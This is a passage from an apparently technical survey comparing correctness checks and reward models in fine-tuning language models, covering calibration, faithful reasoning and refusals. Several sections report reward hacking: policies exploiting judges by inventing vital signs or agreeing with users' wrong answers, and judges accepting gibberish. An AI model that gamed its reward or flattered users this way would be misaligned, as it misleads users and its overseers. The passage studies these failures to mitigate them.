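In practice, the team first trains a policy $\pi_j$ against the uncorrected judge and samples from it. The program then accepts each response with a probability proportional to a weight. If the judge's possible error has a fixed upper limit S, that weight is

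$$w = \frac{1}{\pi_j(y) + (1-\pi_j(y))\,e^{-S/\alpha}}$$

Rare responses get more weight. With S = 1 and α = 0.25, a response with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 36, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets about 1.1. Experts label the accepted responses, the team uses the labels to correct the judge, and training starts again from the original model.

The first test used notes on medical consultations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The team used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. After training, the rate was 19.8% when the eight labelled notes came from the original model and 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

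The notes' quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training. It fell to 0.563 after training with labels from the original model and rose to 0.658 with labels from the envelope. The envelope prevented the large drop but hardly improved the notes by this measure. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored the notes because physicians could not have reviewed thousands of them.

In the second test, the user stated a wrong answer to a trivia question and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers still left the optimized model wrong more than 33% of the time, while using 256 labels from the envelope lowered the rate to 2.1%. Labels on the original model's answers failed because 97% of them went to correct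 answers, which the judge did not overrate.

The second test allowed only two answers per question, so the team could calculate the optimized policy exactly instead of training it. Real training is less exact, and the method needs an extra training run to produce $\pi_j$. Labelling that policy's responses without reweighting them is simpler, but Dandapanthula and colleagues found that the weights were necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response by different amounts.

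### Whether checks are harder to exploit

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a check to be more resistant. A response can't do better than pass, so once it passes, further changes can't improve its result. A reward model's score has no such ceiling, so training can keep favoring responses that score higher. For a given prompt, the share of wrong answers among the responses that pass a check is the same on average whether the program draws 4 samples or 400, whereas best-of-n selects more strongly for errors as n grows.

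The first argument covers only responses that already pass, and the second covers only a single round. Policies do learn to exploit checks during repeated training, as the experiments described earlier show. Even a reward computed by a program can be a poor target. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with such rewards, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

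The most direct comparison here comes from *VerIF* (2025), which trains models to follow instructions. Code tests hard constraints (those a program can verify), and a language model judges soft ones, such as a required tone. The reward rose faster when the language model checked every constraint than when code checked only the hard ones. The paper suggests that the language model may have been easier to exploit. But the two signals covered different constraints, and the ones tested by code may be harder to satisfy.

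Yin's results suggest the opposite. The reward-model runs had no KL penalty, yet mathematical accuracy improved about as much as it did with a correctness check. Sixty rounds of training may have been too few for over-optimization to appear, and the study didn't include a search for exploits. None of these experiments compares how often a policy exploits a check and a reward model after equally hard training against each.

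The evidence best supports the narrower claim that an exact rule applied to a short final answer leaves little to exploit. The language-model judges that Huang's team tested accepted gibberish, so a correctness check loses much of its advantage when it relies on a model to compare answers.

### Using both signals

A correctness check and a reward model make different errors, so several teams combine them. In the four-response example, a program could first discard C and D, which fail the check, then apply the reward model at α = 1 to the rest. A's probability becomes 0.60 and B's 0.40. Every response is now correct, and most are clear.

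Adding the two rewards is less reliable because the result depends on their scales. B passes the check but scores half a point less than C. If passing adds only 0.3 to the reward, C still gets the higher total. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that simply adding the rewards performs poorly. Its method, HERO, uses the check's result to constrain the reward model's scores, so that they add detail without overriding that result. On tasks whose answers are hard to verify, HERO scored 56.5, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 for training with each of two model-based checks alone.

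Verma also recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness when a policy starts to exploit a sum of rewards. This protects against rewarding fluent wrong answers, but the check can still make mistakes. If it rejects a correct answer, that answer also loses its reward for good writing.

The value of each component depends on the task. In VerIF's experiments, removing either the code or the language model lowered performance, but removing the language model lowered it much more, probably because about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested a similar combination on RewardBench v2, which measures how accurately a reward ranks responses, not the quality of a model trained with it. Scoring each response against a list of criteria for its prompt gave 77.0, and an overall quality score gave 80.0.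 Combining the two gave 84.7, and adding code checks raised this only to 85.1.

A training run can also use both signals, each on different prompts. Yin's team trained models on half mathematics and half chat prompts, always using the reward model for chat. Using a correctness check instead of the reward model for mathematics raised the MATH500 score from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 54.0% to 46.5%. The team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the check's scale, which may have affected the balance between mathematics and chat.

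Training with one signal and then the other gave the best mathematics scores. A model trained first on mathematics with a check and then on chat with a reward model reached 83.2% on MATH500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The opposite order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Both sequences involved twice as much training as the single-stage runs, which may explain some of the gain in mathematics. Chat training alone scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 61.2%.

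## Where correctness and human preference part

Even a perfectly accurate correctness check measures only one property of a response. Readers may also care whether the reasoning is sound, whether the response is usable and whether it admits uncertainty, and many requests have no correct answer to check against. Most research on these gaps uses reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward rather than RFT. The same mechanisms also apply to RFT, because both methods favour responses only according to whether they pass, but the size of the effects may differ.

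### Right answers from bad reasoning

An answer check can improve reasoning only indirectly, by favouring whatever reasoning tends to end in the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this indirect effect is real and general. Suppose a share $s$ of the responses to a prompt contains sound reasoning. Let $a_s$ be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $a_u$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. For large groups of samples, GRPO's average advantages are

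$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(a_s-a_u)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s\,(a_s-a_u)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely whenever $a_s$ is greater than $a_u$, an assumption that Wen and colleagues call logical coherence.

In the earlier example, the model uses a sound method 20% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 10% of the time. The advantages are +1.46 for the sound method and −0.36 for guessing. RFT also favors sound reasoning, because the filter multiplies its odds by $a_s/a_u$, which is nine here. This effect shrinks as the two success rates get closer. If unsound reasoning succeeded 85% of the time instead of 10%, filtering would raise the share of sound reasoning only from 20% to 21%.

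To test the argument, Wen's team compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning, counting an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, as Yue's team had found. But the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter count on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The original model had often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a third that contains many physics problems.

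Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can score. They measured two properties of the written reasoning:

- Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The program cuts the reasoning off at successive points, forces the model to answer, and compares the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the reasoning makes no difference, the score is zero.
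- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning stands on its own. GPT-4o-mini reads the reasoning, with the answer removed, and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they don't.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning. On one task, which asks for a series of operations on a matrix, the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

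Yu's team then trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as the model that reasoned, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the model that reasoned did better by 18 points.

This control helps reconcile the two papers. If a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, $a_s$ and $a_u$ are nearly equal, and Wen's formula predicts almost no pressure toward sound reasoning. Models are much less able to do this in competition mathematics. Within ReasoningGym, causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

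The two teams also measured different things, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Wen's judge checks whether the argument is valid, so it would accept a flawless derivation that had no influence on the answer, even though its causal importance would be zero. The models also differed tenfold in size.

The indirect effect can be slow. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and tracked the model's solutions to the training problems. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. On harder problems, the answers improved faster than the reasoning. The team also concedes that its assumption can fail, because a model may have picked up a bad habit in pre-training that happens to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce it.

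### Correct answers that people cannot use

Instructions can be correct and still fail the person who follows them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people step-by-step plans for solving 300 mathematics and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question, without revealing the answer. Each user received one plan at random and saw it one step at a time, with a calculator or web search and a limit of 180 seconds. Across 4,388 attempts, the researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long it took. They combined these measures using a statistical model from educational testing that adjusts for each user's skill.

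In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots per game, and the user has to find her average number of three-point shots per game. One plan works with totals for all 15 games, and the other divides by 15 first. Both lead to the right answer, 3, so a correctness check could not have distinguished them. But only 30% of the users with the first plan answered correctly, compared with all of those with the second. The study averaged about seven attempts per plan, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

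The team also examined 100 failed attempts, by people and by an agent built on GPT-4o, to follow the 25 least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a valid step badly. Less often, the step itself was wrong or unclear, or the person skipped it or copied a number incorrectly. Because the sample included only the least helpful plans, these proportions don't describe plans in general. Still, a check on every step would have passed many plans that failed in use.

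Readability can suffer for the same reason. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, wrote solutions that were hard to read and mixed languages. Wen and colleagues attribute this to faulty habits left over from pre-training. A further explanation is that an answer check returns the same result whether a solution uses one language or three, so it did nothing to discourage the mixing.

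A correctness check can favour long responses. Wen and colleagues note that their formula applies equally to long and short responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are long, and that long responses are right 70% of the time and short ones 50%. One round of filtering multiplies the odds of a long response by 1.4. If the success rates stay the same, 73% of the responses are long after three rounds. A habit of writing long responses, learned on hard problems, may carry over to easy ones that the model solves either way, where the extra length wastes the reader's time.

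Correctness-only training can also make models less likely to follow instructions that don't affect the answer. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe two such failures in models trained on multiple-choice medical questions. The instructions asked for reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, one response only named the right eye drops in the reasoning block and then gave the matching letter. Another response put its reasoning outside the block. Both would pass a check that covers only the final letter.

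### Guessing and confidence

A 0/1 reward also makes guessing the best policy. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, answering scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering still scores higher at 1%. The reward favours an honest refusal only if a wrong answer scores lower than a refusal.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such rewards. The first, from a method called TruthRL, gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. For the second, engineers choose a confidence threshold $p$, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $p/(1-p)$, so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. The table gives the average reward under each rule.

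| Response | 0/1 check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a 20% chance of being right | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| Answer with an 80% chance of being right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering pays only above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, and only above 75% with a penalty of 3.

RFT filters out all honest refusals. Suppose a policy declines a prompt half the time and is right in 20% of the remaining samples. Out of 100 samples, the filter keeps about 10 lucky guesses and discards all 50 refusals, so a model that matched the filtered distribution would never decline.

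There is some evidence that training models to reason makes them less able to abstain from answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which such training reduced this ability by 24% on average, though the average comes from only two pairs of models. The decline included subjects that the training had covered.

A more flexible solution is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that too. A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened, and it is proper if honesty gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the standard example. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the correctness reward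 in a method they call RLCR:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is the result of the check. If the true chance of success is 20%, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.45 on average, while claiming 20% earns 0.04. In general, a model that honestly reports a chance $p$ earns $p^2$, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other proper scoring rules can break this second property. The logarithmic rule, for example, has no lower bound on its scores. If it replaced the Brier score, a guess with an honestly stated 20% confidence would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that honesty and accuracy are compatible under any bounded proper rule if the correctness reward is large enough.

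The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The table compares the original model, GRPO with a 0/1 reward, and RLCR on this task and six others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

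| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the 0/1 reward, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA equaled its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always reported near certainty. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because the model was right more often. On unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the error grew. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. On other tasks its error was still 0.21, so a user could not rely on its stated percentages there.

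A second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and did slightly worse on the other tasks, with an error of 0.24. This method requires running two models but leaves the first unchanged.

In later work, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) question whether calibration can be improved with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and a correctness reward. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362. RLCR reduced the overconfidence but lowered accuracy. Assuming that an overconfident model's more confident responses are more often right, Ma, Wen and colleagues prove that its gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict.

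This is consistent with Damani's theorem, which concerns the best possible policy, not the steps that lead to it. The conflict arises because both gradients adjust the same tokens. Ma's team therefore rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

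They also replaced the pass/fail target for confidence with a mix of the response's own result and the group's pass rate. A single result is a noisy estimate of a 20% chance of passing because it is always 0 or 1. The average of eight results has a standard error of 0.14.

Group averages are especially useful for RFT, because its training set contains only correct answers. A program that graded confidence on that set alone would always give the best score to a stated confidence of 100%. Engineers could instead train the model to state its pass rate on each prompt, which they know before they discard the failures. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) mentions an earlier method that starts with supervised fine-tuning on measured success rates and continues with a Brier-based reward. It also notes that Damani's team tried rewards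 that a model could exploit through its stated confidence, but found no concrete evidence of this on practical datasets.

When models write their confidence as text, in practice they use only a handful of different values, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). Its method instead reads confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens and trains it by ordinary regression. This gave the best accuracy and calibration of the methods the paper compared. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps confidence as text but takes it from both the reasoning and the answer.

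When a model chooses from a fixed list, it needs no separate statement of confidence, because it already gives each option a probability. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts that probability from the reward. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of option $k$, and $d_k$ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The expected update is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,(d_k-\pi_k)\,\nabla\log\pi_k = -\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k(\pi_k-d_k)^2$$

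The right side lowers half the Brier score. A plain 0/1 reward would instead push all the probability onto one option. In three training runs, the Brier-based reward gave lower calibration error than supervised training each time (0.076 compared with 0.093 on average), with accuracy within a point. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) build small models to route court communications and apply the scoring rule directly as a loss. They note that this has the same optimum without the noise of sampling, as long as the correct options are known. Their models can also choose "none of these", with its own calibrated probability.

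### Tasks without a checkable answer

Computing any of these rewards still requires knowing which answers are right. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, call a behaviour open-ended if many different responses would be satisfactory and no easy automatic check can establish whether a response has the desired properties. This description fits advice, creative writing, contested political questions and many decisions about whether to refuse a request.

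Such tasks often have a part that a program can check, and rewarding only that part can damage the rest. Let $u$ be a quality the check ignores, $c$ the pass/fail result and $Z$ the pass rate. The average quality of the responses that pass is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{pass}] = \mathbb{E}[u] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,c)}{Z}$$

Filtering improves an unmeasured quality if responses that are better in that respect pass more often (positive covariance), and worsens it if they pass less often (negative covariance).

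Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence of at most 100 words, and a program checks the word count. Readers rate the warmth of the 40% of drafts within the limit at 5 out of 10 on average, and that of the longer drafts at 7.5. Keeping only the drafts that pass lowers the average warmth from 6.5 to 5 because warm drafts tended to be too long, even though nobody wanted colder letters.

Correctness checks also cover only part of what makes advice good. When someone asks whether to take out a loan, a program can check the interest calculation in the response, but not whether the response asked about the person's income. Filtering on that check improves the model's arithmetic, but it makes the model more likely to ask about income only if responses with correct arithmetic also tend to do so.

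Checking responses against a reference answer is risky when the question is contested. If a dataset records "yes" as the answer to whether voting should be compulsory, every response that argues for "no" fails, and so does every response that sets out both positions. A model fine-tuned on the remaining responses then learns one side of the dispute as though it were a fact. Checking whether a response mentions both sides avoids this, but a response could pass with only a perfunctory sentence for one of them.

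A correct answer can be the wrong response, most clearly when the model should refuse. Suppose the training set includes a dangerous chemistry question with a known answer, and the model refuses it 95% of the time. Every refusal fails the correctness check, so any example kept for that prompt comes from the other 5% and teaches the model to give dangerous help. If training instead rewarded any response containing a refusal, the model could pass by refusing harmless requests too. Engineers can leave dangerous prompts out of RFT, but then the training doesn't teach the model how to respond to them.

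### What people prefer and what helps them

Human preferences, the obvious way to fill these gaps, are also imperfect. A person who can't verify an answer may prefer a confident mistake to an honest expression of doubt, and may favor answers that agree with them. The earlier trivia experiment, in which a judge rewarded agreement, shows how training on a preference for agreement can produce wrong answers.

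Balepur and colleagues tested whether people can pick what will help them. Before attempting a question, users saw both plans and chose the one they expected to make them faster and more accurate. The researchers compared the majority choice with the plan that worked better. They also had GPT-4o and six reward models choose between the plans, and had the GPT-4o agent carry them out. The table shows how often each method identified the plan that helped users more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

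| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Reward models' scores | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's success | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 300 questions split between two subjects, chance could shift each figure by several points, so the ranking of the predictors is uncertain. None came close to reliably identifying the better plan. The reward models agreed with users' preferences more often, 53% to 67% of the time, as expected of models trained on comparisons.

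The program assigned plans at random, so some users received the plan they had chosen and others the one they had rejected. Both groups were about equally fast and accurate, so differences in taste between users don't explain the result.

Preferences instead followed superficial features. Step count, step length, overlap with the question's wording, vocabulary and readability explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37% to 58% in the models', but at most 5% of the variation in what helped. Users preferred shorter plans, while in trivia the models preferred plans with more steps. People therefore don't always reward length, despite the common worry that they do, and a reward model may have a bias that the people it stands in for don't have.

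Some flaws were also hard to foresee. For a trivia question about Andrew Stanton's notable works, most users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Searching for the first phrase led five users to an irrelevant page, and only 67% of users with that plan answered correctly, compared with 100% of users with the other.

The study collected preferences before the plans were used, and people who had tried both plans might have judged better. Its tasks also had right answers, so benefit could be measured separately from preference. A poem or a condolence letter is written largely for the reader's reaction, so the gap between preference and benefit is probably smaller there. Balepur and colleagues don't propose ignoring preferences, and they warn that optimizing only for measured benefit could become paternalistic.

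### Remedies

Yu and colleagues rewarded reasoning directly by adding either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the correctness reward. Increasing one score generally increased the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also measured a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. This score improved too. The extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model almost never solved at the start.

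Showing the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning also worked. Yu's team took eight tasks on which both scores had fallen close to zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. The table shows approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Explanations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
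| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 0.3 without the explanations and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. The explanations came from a stronger model, so they may have taught new methods as well as clearer writing. RFT on the model's own successes might not produce the same gain, because its successes on these tasks contained little usable reasoning.

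For factual questions, a learned model can check each sentence. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses answers that agree with their sources but are still wrong. For example, a document states that the novel *1984* came out in 1949, and a response concludes that Orwell wrote it that year, when he actually wrote it in 1948. The paper's reward model first checks whether a sentence agrees with the documents, then reasons about whether it is true. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained it on queries from Tencent's search engine, for which annotators had labelled each sentence of the responses on both points.

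On unseen answers, its F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model that judged each sentence without the intermediate steps and 0.26 for one that judged whole answers. F1 combines the share of false sentences found with the share of flagged sentences that are false, and a perfect score is 1, so even the best version made many mistakes. When it was used as a reward alongside a second model that scored usefulness, the largest gains were 30.3% in correctness and 35% in usefulness. The second model may account for much of the gain in usefulness.

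Composite rewards add terms for properties that the correctness check doesn't measure. Tarek and Beheshti subtract two penalties from the correctness reward. The first applies if the reasoning block resembles phrases on a list that give away the answer, such as "the correct answer is". The second applies if too many words come before the block. They report better-formatted reasoning, less exploitation and good accuracy. However, the penalties cover only known forms of exploitation. A model could avoid the first by wording its premature answer differently, and neither tests whether the reasoning supports the diagnosis.

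A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model grades the response on each criterion separately. For the condolence letter, the criteria might be that it names the person who died and avoids telling the reader to move on. A program can then score the letter, but only on the qualities that the rubric's writer thought of. The earlier test of prompt-specific criteria suggests that a rubric works best when combined with an overall quality score.

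How the scores are combined also matters. Prasad and colleagues multiply grades for legibility and staying on topic by a score for factual repair, so a very low value on any one nearly removes the reward. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.08 but an average of 0.63.

The factual score comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to label claims in long answers by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the probes learned to predict those labels. During the policy's training, one set of probes flags doubtful claims, the policy retracts or corrects them, and another set scores the repairs. Using probes costs about a ninetieth as much per repair as using Gemini.

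The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of that came from the policy making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed, and 13 came from the repairs fixing the flagged claims. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model and generating 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim.

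The most direct remedy would be to train on what happens when people use a response, which RFT could do by keeping only the plans that helped users succeed. Balepur and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback but did not train a model on it, so whether it would produce more helpful plans remains untested.

In their study, collecting about seven attempts per plan cost $4,000. If half of all users succeed with a plan, an estimate from seven attempts has a standard error of 19 percentage points, which is too large to tell a good plan from a mediocre one. Adjusting for users' skill helps somewhat, and a large company could observe far more attempts. For advice or writing, someone would first have to decide what counts as success.
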